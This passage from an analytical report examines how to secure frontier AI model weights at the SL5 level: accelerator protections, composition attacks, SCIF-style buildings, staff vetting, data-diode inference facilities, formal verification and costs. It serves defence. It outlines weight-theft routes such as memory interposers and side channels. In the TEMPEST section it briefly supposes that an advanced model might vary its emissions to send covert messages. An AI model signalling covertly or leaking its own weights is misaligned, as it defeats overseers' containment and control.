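If the key server accepts any genuine chip, a thief can also buy the same model of server, extract its signing key outside the building and use it to request the weights. The key server should therefore accept only chips in the company's inventory and be reachable only from inside the isolated network. The thief would then need to tamper with one of the listed machines, for example before delivery, but a single forged attestation could still unlock the whole model.

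### What SL5 asks of future chips

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that stay secure even when the host is compromised. Each accelerator would control access to its own memory, and an intruder couldn't override it from the host, even with full privileges there. The accelerator would have its own secure store for keys and an identity fixed during manufacture. Accelerators would check each other's identity directly before exchanging data. A thief who tapped the host's memory would then find nothing readable.

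They also require tamper protection for the accelerator's processing cores and memory, where data must be unencrypted during calculation. Some chip makers are already working on this for other products. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection into the back of its silicon, though this seems to concern its programmable Versal chips, not its AI accelerators.

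Every accelerator would run only firmware (its lowest-level software) that the manufacturer had signed, because altered firmware could switch off all the other protections. But a state that stole the manufacturer's signing key, or forced the manufacturer to use it, could get into every such chip. Customers can't remove that risk by configuring the chip differently.

New hardware features take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to approach chip makers early in the design process. One of their open questions is whether accelerators that meet the requirements will be available in time. For a facility due to open in 2028, the chip maker may already have settled much of the chip's design.

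### When permitted steps add up to a theft

The hardest requirement is to prevent approved software from being used to leak the weights. An accelerator runs a model as a long series of small operations, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers or copying a block, and the host usually controls their order. The accelerator can check that each operation carries a valid signature, but a compromised host might still arrange approved operations in an order that leaks the weights.

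This is difficult to rule out because an operation essential for normal use can also reproduce part of the secret. A model works largely by multiplying its inputs by its weights, and multiplying a weight by one gives the weight itself. If the host could choose both the inputs and where the results go, it might collect the weights piece by piece. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current chips lack a way to prevent it.

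One proposed solution is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for AI accelerators that doesn't rely on the host processor for security. The company approves a sequence of operations in advance, and the accelerator's firmware makes sure they run in that order. A host that inserted an extra copying step would break the sequence. But the chip maker has to build this into its firmware, so an AI company can't adopt it alone.

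The alternative is to merge the small operations into larger programs, called fused kernels. The host can start a fused kernel but can't rearrange the steps inside it. The company then has to verify that no kernel leaks data, alone or combined with others. This approach doesn't require the chip maker's help, but Thiergart and colleagues expect it to make the software more complex. Fused kernels are also harder to change, and the company has to repeat the verification after every change.

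Both methods suit inference best, because a finished model repeats much the same operations for every token. Research is less predictable, because someone studying a model's internal workings wants to read numbers that users never see, and may want different ones every hour. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either method is practical for training, fine-tuning or this kind of study. If neither is, the best-protected chips may suit only facilities that run finished models, and researchers would have to accept weaker protection or slower work.

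### A sealed box for weights

RAND suggested a more ambitious idea for SL5, a tamper-proof device similar to a hardware security module that would run a model without ever releasing its weights. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked developing such a device eighth among priorities in AI security, and wider use of confidential computing fourth.

Existing hardware security modules only have to protect tiny keys. A 32-byte key is about 30 billion times smaller than a terabyte of weights, and using it takes little computing. A sealed box for a frontier model would have to contain at least eight H200-sized accelerators, the links between them, and enough power and cooling to run them continuously.

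Repairs would also be a problem, because hardware in a large AI data centre fails daily. If a module erased its keys whenever someone opened it, as a tamper-proof device should, technicians couldn't replace just the faulty part. They would have to replace the whole module and load the weights into the new one. Smaller modules would waste less hardware per failure, but a large model would have to be spread over several of them, with more links to protect.

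### Locking weights to approved machines

The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is much closer to practical use. It is meant for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own machines. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), an OPAQUE executive says that it "protects the model from the customer". The developer signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets them. The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change.

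OPAQUE says it has run the key exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. But the quick-start example in the publicly downloadable version runs in an ordinary program with made-up attestation reports and a placeholder key. That version's 91 tests check whether the software follows the standard's rules, but they skip the cryptographic verification of accelerators. A developer would still have to test the machines that will hold its model.

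The standard also provides no way to distinguish a protected chip's valid signature from one made by someone who has extracted the chip's key. OPAQUE acknowledges this, and Pogorelec calls it a sharp limit. Withdrawing access doesn't help once a thief has a readable copy, because the copy can be used without the developer's key server.

This limit matters most in the situation the standard was written for, where the customer owns the building, employs the technicians and can spend as long as it likes with the servers. A bank that wants to keep its supplier has little reason to attack its own hardware, so the standard may be good enough for many commercial deals. If the customer is a foreign government, or a company that a foreign government can give orders to, the developer is relying on chips whose makers don't promise protection against people with access to the rack.

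## Buildings, staff and suppliers

Current chips can't reliably protect data from someone with physical access to them, so an enclave has to control who can reach the racks and what hardware they bring. Thiergart and colleagues start from the US government's rules for a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building accredited for handling classified intelligence. People in the field call these rules ICD 705, after the directive that introduced them.

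A government official approves the design of a SCIF before construction and accredits the finished facility. In the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager does both. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Their doubt is reasonable because the officer's employer loses money every week the building stays shut.

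### Walls, pipes and cables

The draft divides each site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Every machine and terminal on the isolated network has to be in a Red Zone. A Black Zone has no network path to protected information, so the reception desk and canteen can go there without special construction.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form one continuous barrier so that nobody can climb in over a false ceiling or listen through a gap. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), the detailed manual for ICD 705, describes a light basic wall with three layers of plasterboard and some sound insulation. A facility that stores secrets in the open and has no outer layers of security also needs steel mesh or plywood in its walls. These walls muffle conversations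 and slow intruders down, but guards still have to catch them.

The manual treats ducts and pipes as part of the barrier and tells builders to keep openings in floors and ceilings to a minimum. That is difficult in an AI data centre, which needs large cooling pipes because almost all the electricity it uses turns into heat. To cool a 100-megawatt hall with water that warms by 10°C on the way through, pumps must move about 2.4 tonnes of water per second. At two metres per second, that flow needs a pipe 1.2 metres across, wide enough to crawl through, and a second to carry the water back. Narrower pipes are harder to crawl through, but the site needs more of them, and staff have to seal and check every opening.

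Pumps and valves also need controllers. Stolen data could leave through a data cable that connects a temperature sensor in the Red Zone to a control room outside. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several Red Zones share.

Builders are another risk because they can hide a microphone or a cable in a wall. The manual says US companies should design and build SCIFs using US citizens, although it also allows permanent residents. Companies often expand AI data centres that are already running, so they would also need barriers between construction workers and the halls in use. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 experts, notes that security is simpler and cheaper to include at the start than to add later.

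### Doors, alarms and guards

A one-person booth with interlocking doors stops an intruder from following an employee inside or using a borrowed badge. A rack of servers won't fit in the booth, so the site also needs a loading bay that works like an airlock, where guards can search a delivery with both doors shut.

Sensors at the entrances and motion detectors inside are meant to catch anyone who gets in another way. Guards have to respond within 5 minutes if secrets are in the open, or 15 minutes if they are in approved safes. Servers can't run inside a safe, so a data hall would presumably need the 5-minute response. The government manual lets officials extend that limit to 15 minutes where fences or other outer layers make early detection more likely.

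That extension would be risky here. Installing the device used in the DDRop attack took only a few minutes alone with a server, so even a five-minute guard response is fast enough only if the alarm sounds well before an intruder reaches a rack. A guard running at 12 kilometres per hour covers one kilometre in five minutes, so a large site needs several guard posts.

Motion detectors are also of little use in a hall where technicians work day and night. A company could divide the hall into locked sections and leave the detectors on wherever nobody is making repairs.

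### Stray radio and power-line signals

Electronic circuits give off faint radio waves, and the power they draw varies with the calculations they perform. A spy who records these signals may be able to work out some of the data. TEMPEST is the US government's name for its defences against such leaks. The SL5 draft requires radio shielding around Red Zones. It also requires equipment that hides variations in power use from anyone monitoring the power lines, and bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones inside the zones.

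These leaks endanger keys much more than weights. If a spy could recover one bit per second, stealing a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years, but stealing a 32-byte encryption key would take just over four minutes. The spy would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, perhaps from a courier's disk. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an advanced model might deliberately vary its machines' emissions to send messages.

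Racks that process protected models also need their own shielded enclosures. The specification requires 100 decibels of shielding across a wide range of frequencies, which lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. Small gaps can ruin the shielding, so every opening for power, cooling or data needs careful design. Opening the door to replace a part also breaks the shield.

Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that racks need the full specification. The *In Compliance Magazine* article "SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design" describes growing industry confusion about the requirements even for ordinary SCIFs. IAPS says that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks, and that outside researchers struggle to study it because the designs are secret. A company could therefore spend heavily on shielding without knowing how much its chips leak.

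### Who may go inside

Thiergart and colleagues give every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), based on its access to protected models and critical systems. Each level carries the obligations of the levels below it and adds more.

| Level | Main obligations | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
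| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Giving notice of travel, following two-approval rules | Interviews with the employee and references |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for people in charge of weights, restrictions after leaving | The same interviews, plus intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems |

Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances. The company repeats its screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

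Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers' technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit. Two authorised people must be present at all times. These rules are meant to stop a lone insider from opening a server unobserved.

The vetting and escort rules make sense in a machine room, but researchers' terminals are in Red Zones too. Taken literally, the draft would require a company with 1,000 researchers on the isolated network to vet them all to the level meant for people in charge of weights, or escort them all day. If one escort could watch ten people, escorting them all would take 100 escorts at a time. A later version could fix this by setting separate rules for offices and machine rooms.

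Operations on protected weights or their keys also need two approvals, at least one from a SenL-5 employee. A company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone.

Both rules fail if a spy service recruits two people who work together. Suppose a company has 50 SenL-5 staff and two of them are spies. If software picks one pair at random each day, the spies will be paired about once every 1,225 days, or 3.4 years. If staff choose their own partners, the spies could pair up the next day. NIST's guidance suggests rotating these duties for this reason.

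### Can a company recognise a spy?

In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that the engineer wasn't charged with espionage and that the government hadn't said whether the engineer acted alone.

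The engineer had attended MIT, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). An ordinary background check would probably have found a strong candidate. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes possible warning signs. The engineer allegedly used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was recruiting for a new AI venture. If so, monitoring and a duty to report foreign contacts would have been more likely to catch the problem than screening before hiring.

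Thiergart and colleagues call their system the strongest that a private company can feasibly run, but doubt that it is enough against the most capable states. A company can check public records, call former employers and conduct interviews, but it can't search intelligence agencies' files, where links to a foreign spy service are most likely to appear. RAND's experts expected most top-priority state operations to succeed in getting a spy hired at an average technology company.

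AI companies are trying to improve their security by hiring more counterintelligence staff. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for this work in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. A security consultant quoted in the article says demand for experienced people exceeds supply.

The government may help AI companies vet their staff. A June 2026 presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which lists help with vetting as one form these partnerships could take. In December the National Security Agency said it was working with AI companies against foreign spies who "are actively targeting their models, research, and people"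 (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Neither amounts to a clearance programme for AI researchers.

Even a government clearance doesn't guarantee that an employee is loyal. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow. A company should therefore assume that at least one spy will get through and limit what each employee can reach. Such limits also don't require investigating anyone's private life. Former OpenAI staff told reporters that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores, and that the shared store doesn't contain model weights.

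### Researchers from many countries

A ban on foreign nationals would exclude many of the people who build these models. Just Security cites an estimate from 2023 that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the US were born or educated abroad. That figure includes people who have since become citizens, so a ban would affect a smaller but still large share. In 2024, 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China.

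Export law already creates problems for these employees. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the order on 30 June.

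Just Security recommends vetting people according to the damage they could do. For most employees, employers would check only immigration status and official watchlists. Those who use unreleased models or run tests involving weapons would also answer questions about their foreign contacts, travel and finances. The few who could move model weights would face the most thorough investigation. Some jobs would remain closed to some nationalities, because US policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals to receive weapons-related technical data.

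This approach is better than a general ban, partly because nationality is a poor guide to who will spy. A citizen with large debts may be easy to bribe, and a state can choose recruits whose passports raise no suspicion. But a researcher whose parents live under a government that might threaten them is vulnerable, through no fault of their own. A company could keep that person out of the small group that handles weights without ending their research career. If it treats them as a suspect, they could go and work elsewhere. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes the visas and generous grants that China now offers scientists.

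### Privacy and the right to answer an accusation

Spies are so rare that most of the people a company suspects will be innocent. Suppose two of its 2,000 employees are spies, and a check catches 80% of spies but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It will flag about 40 innocent people and one or two spies. The SL5 draft allows the company to suspend access when warning signs appear, which could take someone off the most important project in their field. If foreign relatives count as a warning sign, most of the people wrongly flagged will be immigrants.

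In California, where most leading AI companies are based, an employer who commissions an outside investigation of an employee must disclose its scope, get written permission and let the employee request a copy of the report. A counterintelligence specialist told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see such an assessment.

Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. Congress could also exempt certain AI jobs from the state rules. This would solve the legal problem, but an employee might lose their job over an accusation that neither they nor their employer could read. Such a system would need an independent reviewer who can see the evidence and overturn the decision.

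Ongoing monitoring of staff raises similar concerns. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the monitoring they want is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois. Monitoring for leaks can also reveal who has contacted a regulator, a union or a doctor. A company can reduce this risk by recording in detail what staff do on protected systems and not monitoring their private accounts.

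### Suppliers and foreign parts

The draft also requires a list of suppliers that records what each provides and how much damage a bad part could do. If staff find a tampered power supply, the list helps them trace others from the same source. Contracts must require suppliers to hold their own suppliers to the security requirements.

Thiergart and colleagues want several sources for critical parts where possible. This works well for the paired encryption devices between sites, because a spy has to get through both. A second supplier of accelerators protects against shortages but can make theft easier. If a company runs copies of its model on chips from two makers, a spy needs a way into only one maker's chips to steal it. A state with an independent 5% chance of a hidden way into each maker's chips would have a nearly 10% chance of a way into at least one.

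The Foundation for American Innovation notes that few companies sell the specialised hardware, which leaves most buyers with little choice and weakens their ability to demand security features. These suppliers are also targets for espionage.

AI data centres also depend on some components made in China. IAPS warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation, and recommends that governments identify these dependencies and move production to more trusted countries. Until then, a company can put foreign-made cooling and power equipment in a Black Zone. A backdoor in that equipment would have no network path to the weights, but it could still shut off the cooling and stop the computers.

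### What inspection can find

The draft calls for testing a sample of accelerators before the company accepts a delivery. Staff check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They also inspect critical hardware, for example with X-rays and electrical measurements, before first use and periodically afterwards.

Sampling is good at finding common problems. If 1% of 10,000 chips are counterfeit, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If a spy service has tampered with only five chips, the chance of including any of them is 14%. The company would have to inspect every chip to be sure of including all five, and even then it might not recognise the tampering.

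Inspection protects much better against tampering during delivery than against a compromised manufacturer. An X-ray can reveal an extra component on a circuit board, but it is very unlikely to reveal a few altered transistors among the tens of billions in an accelerator. Electrical tests can also miss a backdoor that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal. If someone added the backdoor to the design, every chip would contain it, so inspectors would have no clean chip for comparison.

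### Replacing one failed accelerator

Suppose a site has 50,000 accelerators and 5% of them fail each year, which is about seven a day. If one starts producing errors at 3 a.m., software moves its work to a spare.

In an ordinary data centre, a technician might open the server within the hour and video-call the manufacturer for advice. Technicians in a Red Zone can't make video calls because cameras are banned. If they need the manufacturer's engineer, he or she has to come in person, with an escort.

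Most repairs can wait, so technicians could enter only once a day to do all seven. Even if each failure stopped a whole rack of 72 accelerators, at most 504 would be idle at once, or about 1% of the total. The site would need enough spares to cover them.

Before the round starts, two people approve removing the failed chip from the key server's list. The chip can then no longer obtain the key to the weights, even if somebody carries it out of the building. Two SenL-5 technicians leave their phones outside, pass through the double doors, switch off the server and open the shielded rack. Any other machines in that rack must either stop too or run with only the building's shielding.

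The manufacturer would normally want a broken accelerator back under warranty. The accelerator's main memory soon loses its contents without power, but the chip still holds its identity key and may be unable to confirm that it has erased anything else. The safest course is to check whether tampering caused the failure, then destroy the accelerator on site.

Staff take the replacement accelerator from a locked store of parts they have already inspected. If they choose it at random, a spy who tampered with a chip before delivery can't predict which machine that chip will go into. Once the new accelerator passes its attestation check, two people approve adding it to the list, and the key server releases the key.

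The risk is greatest while the server is open. A corrupt technician could slip an interposer under a memory module, and a colleague who doesn't know what the board should look like might watch without noticing. Both technicians therefore need to be hardware experts with the highest level of vetting, and guards should count every part that goes in or out. With 2,500 repairs a year, even an expert's attention will fade. Software could compare photographs of the board before and after each repair, but this would require an exception to the company's ban on cameras.

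## Facilities that only run finished models

Sites with 50,000 accelerators and seven repairs a day are mainly for training. A facility that only runs a finished model for a few thousand people can be much smaller and doesn't need researchers inside. In August 2026, RAND proposed a secure inference data centre, the most direct proposal so far for a separate SL5 facility of this kind.

RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, but now says that such facilities "can be built today with proven technologies". The new design makes SL5 easier to achieve because the facility does much less.

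### Why a finished model is easier to protect

Tampering is easier to detect in finished weights than during training, because finished weights never change. Staff can record the weights' hash on arrival and recalculate it every day, which will reveal even a single altered number. During training, the weights change at every step and nobody knows the correct numbers in advance, so slight sabotage is hard to spot. A malicious question can still make a finished model give a bad answer, but it won't affect later answers if the machines clear their working memory afterwards, whereas a poisoned training document can affect every answer the model ever gives.

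An inference program can also stay the same for a long time, so staff can spend months checking one version, whereas researchers constantly rewrite training code. Staff have less incoming data to screen, too. A 500-word question is about 3 kilobytes, so 100,000 of them a day come to 300 megabytes, while the training data for a large model runs to many terabytes.

Fewer people need to enter a facility that only runs finished models. If a facility has 1,000 accelerators and 5% fail each year, it loses about four a month. Even if each failure stops a whole server of eight, technicians who visit once a month will find about 33 accelerators idle, or 3% of the total.

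The staff of an inference facility also don't need to know how the model was trained, so they can't leak the training methods. There is little established guidance for securing training. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most common security standards weren't designed for it.

An inference facility cannot undo a theft of the model's weights during training. If a thief already has the weights, the facility protects only its users' questions and the integrity of its own copy.

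### Deciding what to leave out

In March 2026, Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young presented *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, which uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to plan such a facility. Engineers use STPA to find out how a complex system could cause an accident. Analysts begin by listing the losses they can't accept, such as theft of the weights. They then map which person or machine controls each step, and look for actions that could lead to a loss, such as releasing an answer before anyone has checked it. For each dangerous action, they write a rule that the design has to enforce.

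Comer and Young removed every step and feature the data centre could do without, then worked out how to control what was left. Security teams often list attacks and add a defence against each, but Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". The table lists their choices and a likely benefit of each.

| Design question | Choice | Likely benefit |
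|---|---|---|
| Availability | Tolerates delays and interruptions | Staff can stop the machines whenever something looks wrong |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Intruders can't log in remotely or send a false update |
| Equipment | Custom, for a single purpose | Fewer unused features to exploit |
| Deliveries | Restricted | Fewer parts to inspect |
| Staff on site | As few as possible | Fewer people to bribe |

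Comer and Young compare such a facility to a factory that takes in certain materials and makes only one kind of product.

These choices closely match the design RAND published five months later. But Comer and Young say that the method needed subject experts to produce accurate results. If nobody lists a loss, the analysis won't produce a rule to prevent it. For example, a team that thought only about theft might design a facility that protects its weights well but still gives out sabotaged advice.

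### Questions and answers over one-way links

RAND's design divides the facility into strict partitions and uses data diodes to control what passes between them. A common type has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so it can't send anything back, whatever software an intruder installs there.

Most network connections need traffic in both directions, because the receiver confirms what has arrived and requests anything missing. A diode blocks these replies, so the sender has to transmit extra data in case some is lost. If a question is split into ten pieces and each has a 1% chance of being lost, about 10% of questions will arrive incomplete. Sending every piece twice cuts this to about 0.1%, as long as the losses are independent.

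A question-and-answer service needs one diode for each direction. In a simple version, an analyst types a question at a terminal, which numbers it and sends it through the inbound diode. A small device called a gate checks the question's length and format before passing it to the model. A separate gate checks the answer and sends it through the outbound diode to the analyst's screen, with the same number. If no answer arrives within ten minutes, the analyst asks again.

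Together, the two diodes form a loop, so an intruder who controlled the computers at both ends could still send commands in and get data out. But the diodes force all outgoing data through one known exit. The inbound gate is easier to attack because it handles text from outside, but an intruder who takes it over can't pull the weights out through it. The outbound gate handles only answers, so it can be very simple, but it still has to limit how fast data leaves because an intruder could disguise the weights as answers.

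*Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) avoids the loop by running the model on the user's own terminal, which receives data by broadcast or through a diode and has no connection back to any outside network. This hides the user's questions well, but it puts a copy of the weights in every terminal, so it suits open-weight models better than secret ones.

### From concept to circuit

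In RAND's "concept-to-circuit" approach, designers start with what the facility has to do, build each part for a single purpose with as few features as possible, and carry the security requirements down to the electronics. They use formal verification for the most important parts and for the protocols that govern exchanges between partitions. This means writing a specification, an exact description of what a part must do, and proving mathematically that the part always meets it.

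A simplified outbound gate shows how such a proof works. The gate may send at most L bytes per second and keeps a count, c, of the bytes it has sent in the current second. It follows two rules:

- If c is less than L, it may send one byte and add 1 to c.
- When a new second begins, it sets c back to 0.

The count c starts at 0. The gate adds 1 only when c is below the limit L, and a reset only lowers c. So c never exceeds L, whatever data arrives and whatever an intruder does to the machines behind the gate.

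Testing can't offer the same certainty. If the gate stored its count as a 64-bit number, trying every possible value of that number alone would take about 585 years at a billion per second. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), from the US National Academies, calls formal methods the "gold standard" for high-assurance systems.

The proof still depends on assumptions about the physical gate. If someone makes the gate's clock run twice as fast, the gate will send 2L bytes in each real second. Someone might also run a second cable around the gate, or the designers might have set L too high. The forum post *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* makes the general point that a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

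Within those limits, a proof has an advantage over a list of known attacks. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* explains that a proof can rule out attack methods nobody has thought of, provided that people have written down the right requirements. This is especially useful against a state with secret techniques.

### How much work a proof takes

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger example, in which researchers at Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify security properties of the code library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. They checked the machine code that processors run, so they would also catch any mistake introduced in translating the source code. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The project took four weeks, according to a news report that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification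 of the Signal Protocol Using AI*.

A proof-checking program called Lean verified every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the agents that wrote it. But the proof depends on about 26,000 lines that specify what the code should do and how the processor behaves, and people have to trust that those lines are right. A reviewer reading 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours, or more than six working weeks, to read them all.

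The researchers found no new flaws in the parts of Signal they covered. When they tried older versions with known flaws, the system identified the flaws. However, the VPNLab article *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* notes that the proof didn't cover side-channel attacks, key generation, group chats or the phone apps. An enclave's designers couldn't ignore the first two, because a state that can predict a key or pick it up from stray signals doesn't need to find a mistake in the encryption code.

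AI is greatly reducing the labor this work requires. *High Voltage*, by the software company Galois, says that experts often take years to verify even a modest program by hand. With funding from RAND, Galois and the company Math, Inc. are attempting to use AI to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, widely used software for encrypted connections, in days or weeks. In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

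As proofs take less effort, deciding what to prove becomes a bigger share of the work. IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's proposal for a national programme, notes that leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code. Even if AI could prove things about all of it, people would still have to decide what each part should do and check that the specifications were right. This is a strong argument for RAND's approach of leaving features out, because it reduces the number of specifications people have to write and check.

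No proof of this kind makes the model trustworthy. Apostol Vassilev of NIST has proved mathematically that there will always be some way to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules. A more realistic aim is to put verified limits around the model. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) describes this as a potential use of formal methods. If someone prompts the model to leak its weights, the outbound gate still limits how fast data can leave, but it can't detect bad advice that the model gives an analyst.

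### Who could use such a facility

RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Intelligence analysts are the best fit. They already work in restricted buildings, ask about things that need to stay secret, and can often wait a few minutes for an answer. Emergency response is a less obvious choice. An isolated facility would keep working during an attack on the internet, which could be very valuable. But information changes quickly in a crisis, and Comer and Young's plan allows delays and interruptions. An emergency agency would need steady updates through the inbound diode, and probably a second facility in case the first stopped.

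Because the software is fixed, users may also fall behind the newest models. Operators can load a new model's weights through a fast inbound diode in minutes if it has the same architecture as the old one, but if it needs a different inference program, they have to verify that program first. If verification took six months and a new model came out every three, the facility would always be about two models behind. That might not matter to an analyst who mostly summarises documents, but it probably would matter to one defending a network against the newest hacking models.

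The design is least suited to automated AI research, the workload with the strongest case for SL5. A model doing this work has to run experiments, learn from the results and train successors, and a facility with fixed software allows none of that. The model could at most suggest plans for other machines to carry out. RAND's facility is therefore a poor substitute for the larger one the SL5 Task Force has in mind, which includes training.

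### Whether today's technology is enough

Much of RAND's claim is easy to accept because data diodes, guarded buildings and formal verification all exist. The accelerators are the weak point. The SL5 Task Force found that current accelerators depend on the host processor for their security and can't stop a compromised host from combining approved operations to leak the weights.

Strict partitions make this less dangerous. With no network and fixed software, an intruder can reach the host only through a malicious question, a tampered part or a person with access. If a question exploits a flaw in the inference program and takes over the host, the intruder might be able to read the weights, but could send them out only through the outbound gate, at the permitted speed. With the chips the Task Force wants, the intruder couldn't read the weights.

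A facility with today's chips could therefore work, but with one fewer layer of protection. If each layer independently stops half of the attacks that reach it, losing one doubles the share that succeed. The missing layer matters more against a corrupt technician, because neither the diodes nor the gates would stop someone from tampering with a server's memory and carrying the results out by hand.

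Building custom parts doesn't solve the problem either. A small team can design and verify a simple gate, but an accelerator is far more complex, so a facility built soon would almost certainly have to buy commercial ones. Their makers keep the designs secret, so the facility's designers could verify every circuit in the parts around the weights, but not the chips that hold the weights in readable form.

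RAND's claim is convincing for a small facility that handles only text and has a few thousand users. It is much less certain that the facility would reach SL5 until someone builds one and skilled attackers try to break in. RAND recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes. A first prototype could run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, so that professional hackers could try to steal the weights without putting a secret model at risk.

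## What a high-security tier costs in money and speed

A prototype would also give a much better idea of the cost. Until one is built, planners have to combine a few public figures with rough assumptions. Even these estimates show where most of the money goes, and they suggest that idle computers and slower research can cost a company more than walls and guards.

### What the public figures cover

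Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions in funding", but doesn't say how many facilities this would cover or whether it includes the computers. For comparison, US operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres, according to IAPS. If they invest $300 billion in a year, a $30 billion programme would equal a tenth of that.

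Ordinary data centres spend little on physical security. *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025), a paper from the US security industry's trade association, gives an older rule of thumb of 1 to 1.5% of construction costs. Many projects now need more, but budgets are often 5% or less, and some of the largest companies spend under 1%. The association's members sell security equipment, so they have an interest in calling these budgets too small. The percentages leave out the computers, which usually cost far more than the building.

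An enclave's walls, shielding and double doors would take a much larger share, though how much larger depends on the threat. Thiergart and colleagues apply only some of the government's SCIF rules, and which ones depends on the company's aims. A company worried only about theft of weights and keys may need fewer measures than one also worried about sabotage or stolen research methods.

Shielding is cheaper if the owner can accept small leaks. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a study from the AI safety institute MIRI, examines how inspectors could add defences to a data centre whose owner might cheat. In the study, tolerating a few kilobits per second of hidden traffic substantially reduced the cost. At five kilobits per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 51 years to leak, but an encryption key would still leak almost at once. The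 study also assumes that a cheat who gets caught once has lost, which may not be true of a spy who has already copied a key.

Guards are cheap by comparison. One post needs about five people to cover every hour of the week and allow for holidays. If each person costs $100,000 a year, ten posts cost $5 million a year. Dunton reports that data centre operators are trying to replace guards with cameras and software, and that some users have cut false alarms by as much as 90% this way. An enclave can also use cameras and software in place of guards at its outer fence. Inside Red Zones this would save less on staff, because the SL5 draft requires escorts for most visitors and at least two authorised people at all times.

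### What a 60% premium might pay for

The table compares two imaginary 100-megawatt data centres that do the same amount of work over five years. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Ordinary | High-security |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling | $1.0 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Computers | $3.0 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Running costs | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Total | $5.0 billion | $8.0 billion |

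The secure site costs 60% more. Its computer budget is higher because protected chips run more slowly and because it needs custom parts and spares. Most of the extra running cost goes to specialists who test code, inspect hardware and repair machines. The ten guard posts cost only $25 million over the five years.

The computers affect the total cost more than the building does. Doubling the cost of the building alone would raise the total by only 20%. If the computers cost 5% more than ordinary ones instead of 40% more, the premium for the whole site would fall from 60% to 39%. A company therefore has good reason to measure how much chip protections slow its own models before it debates the building's physical protections.

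### A small tier against securing everything

A company can estimate the effect on its whole computing budget with one formula:

added cost = share of work in the tier × (cost of an hour's work inside ÷ cost outside − 1)

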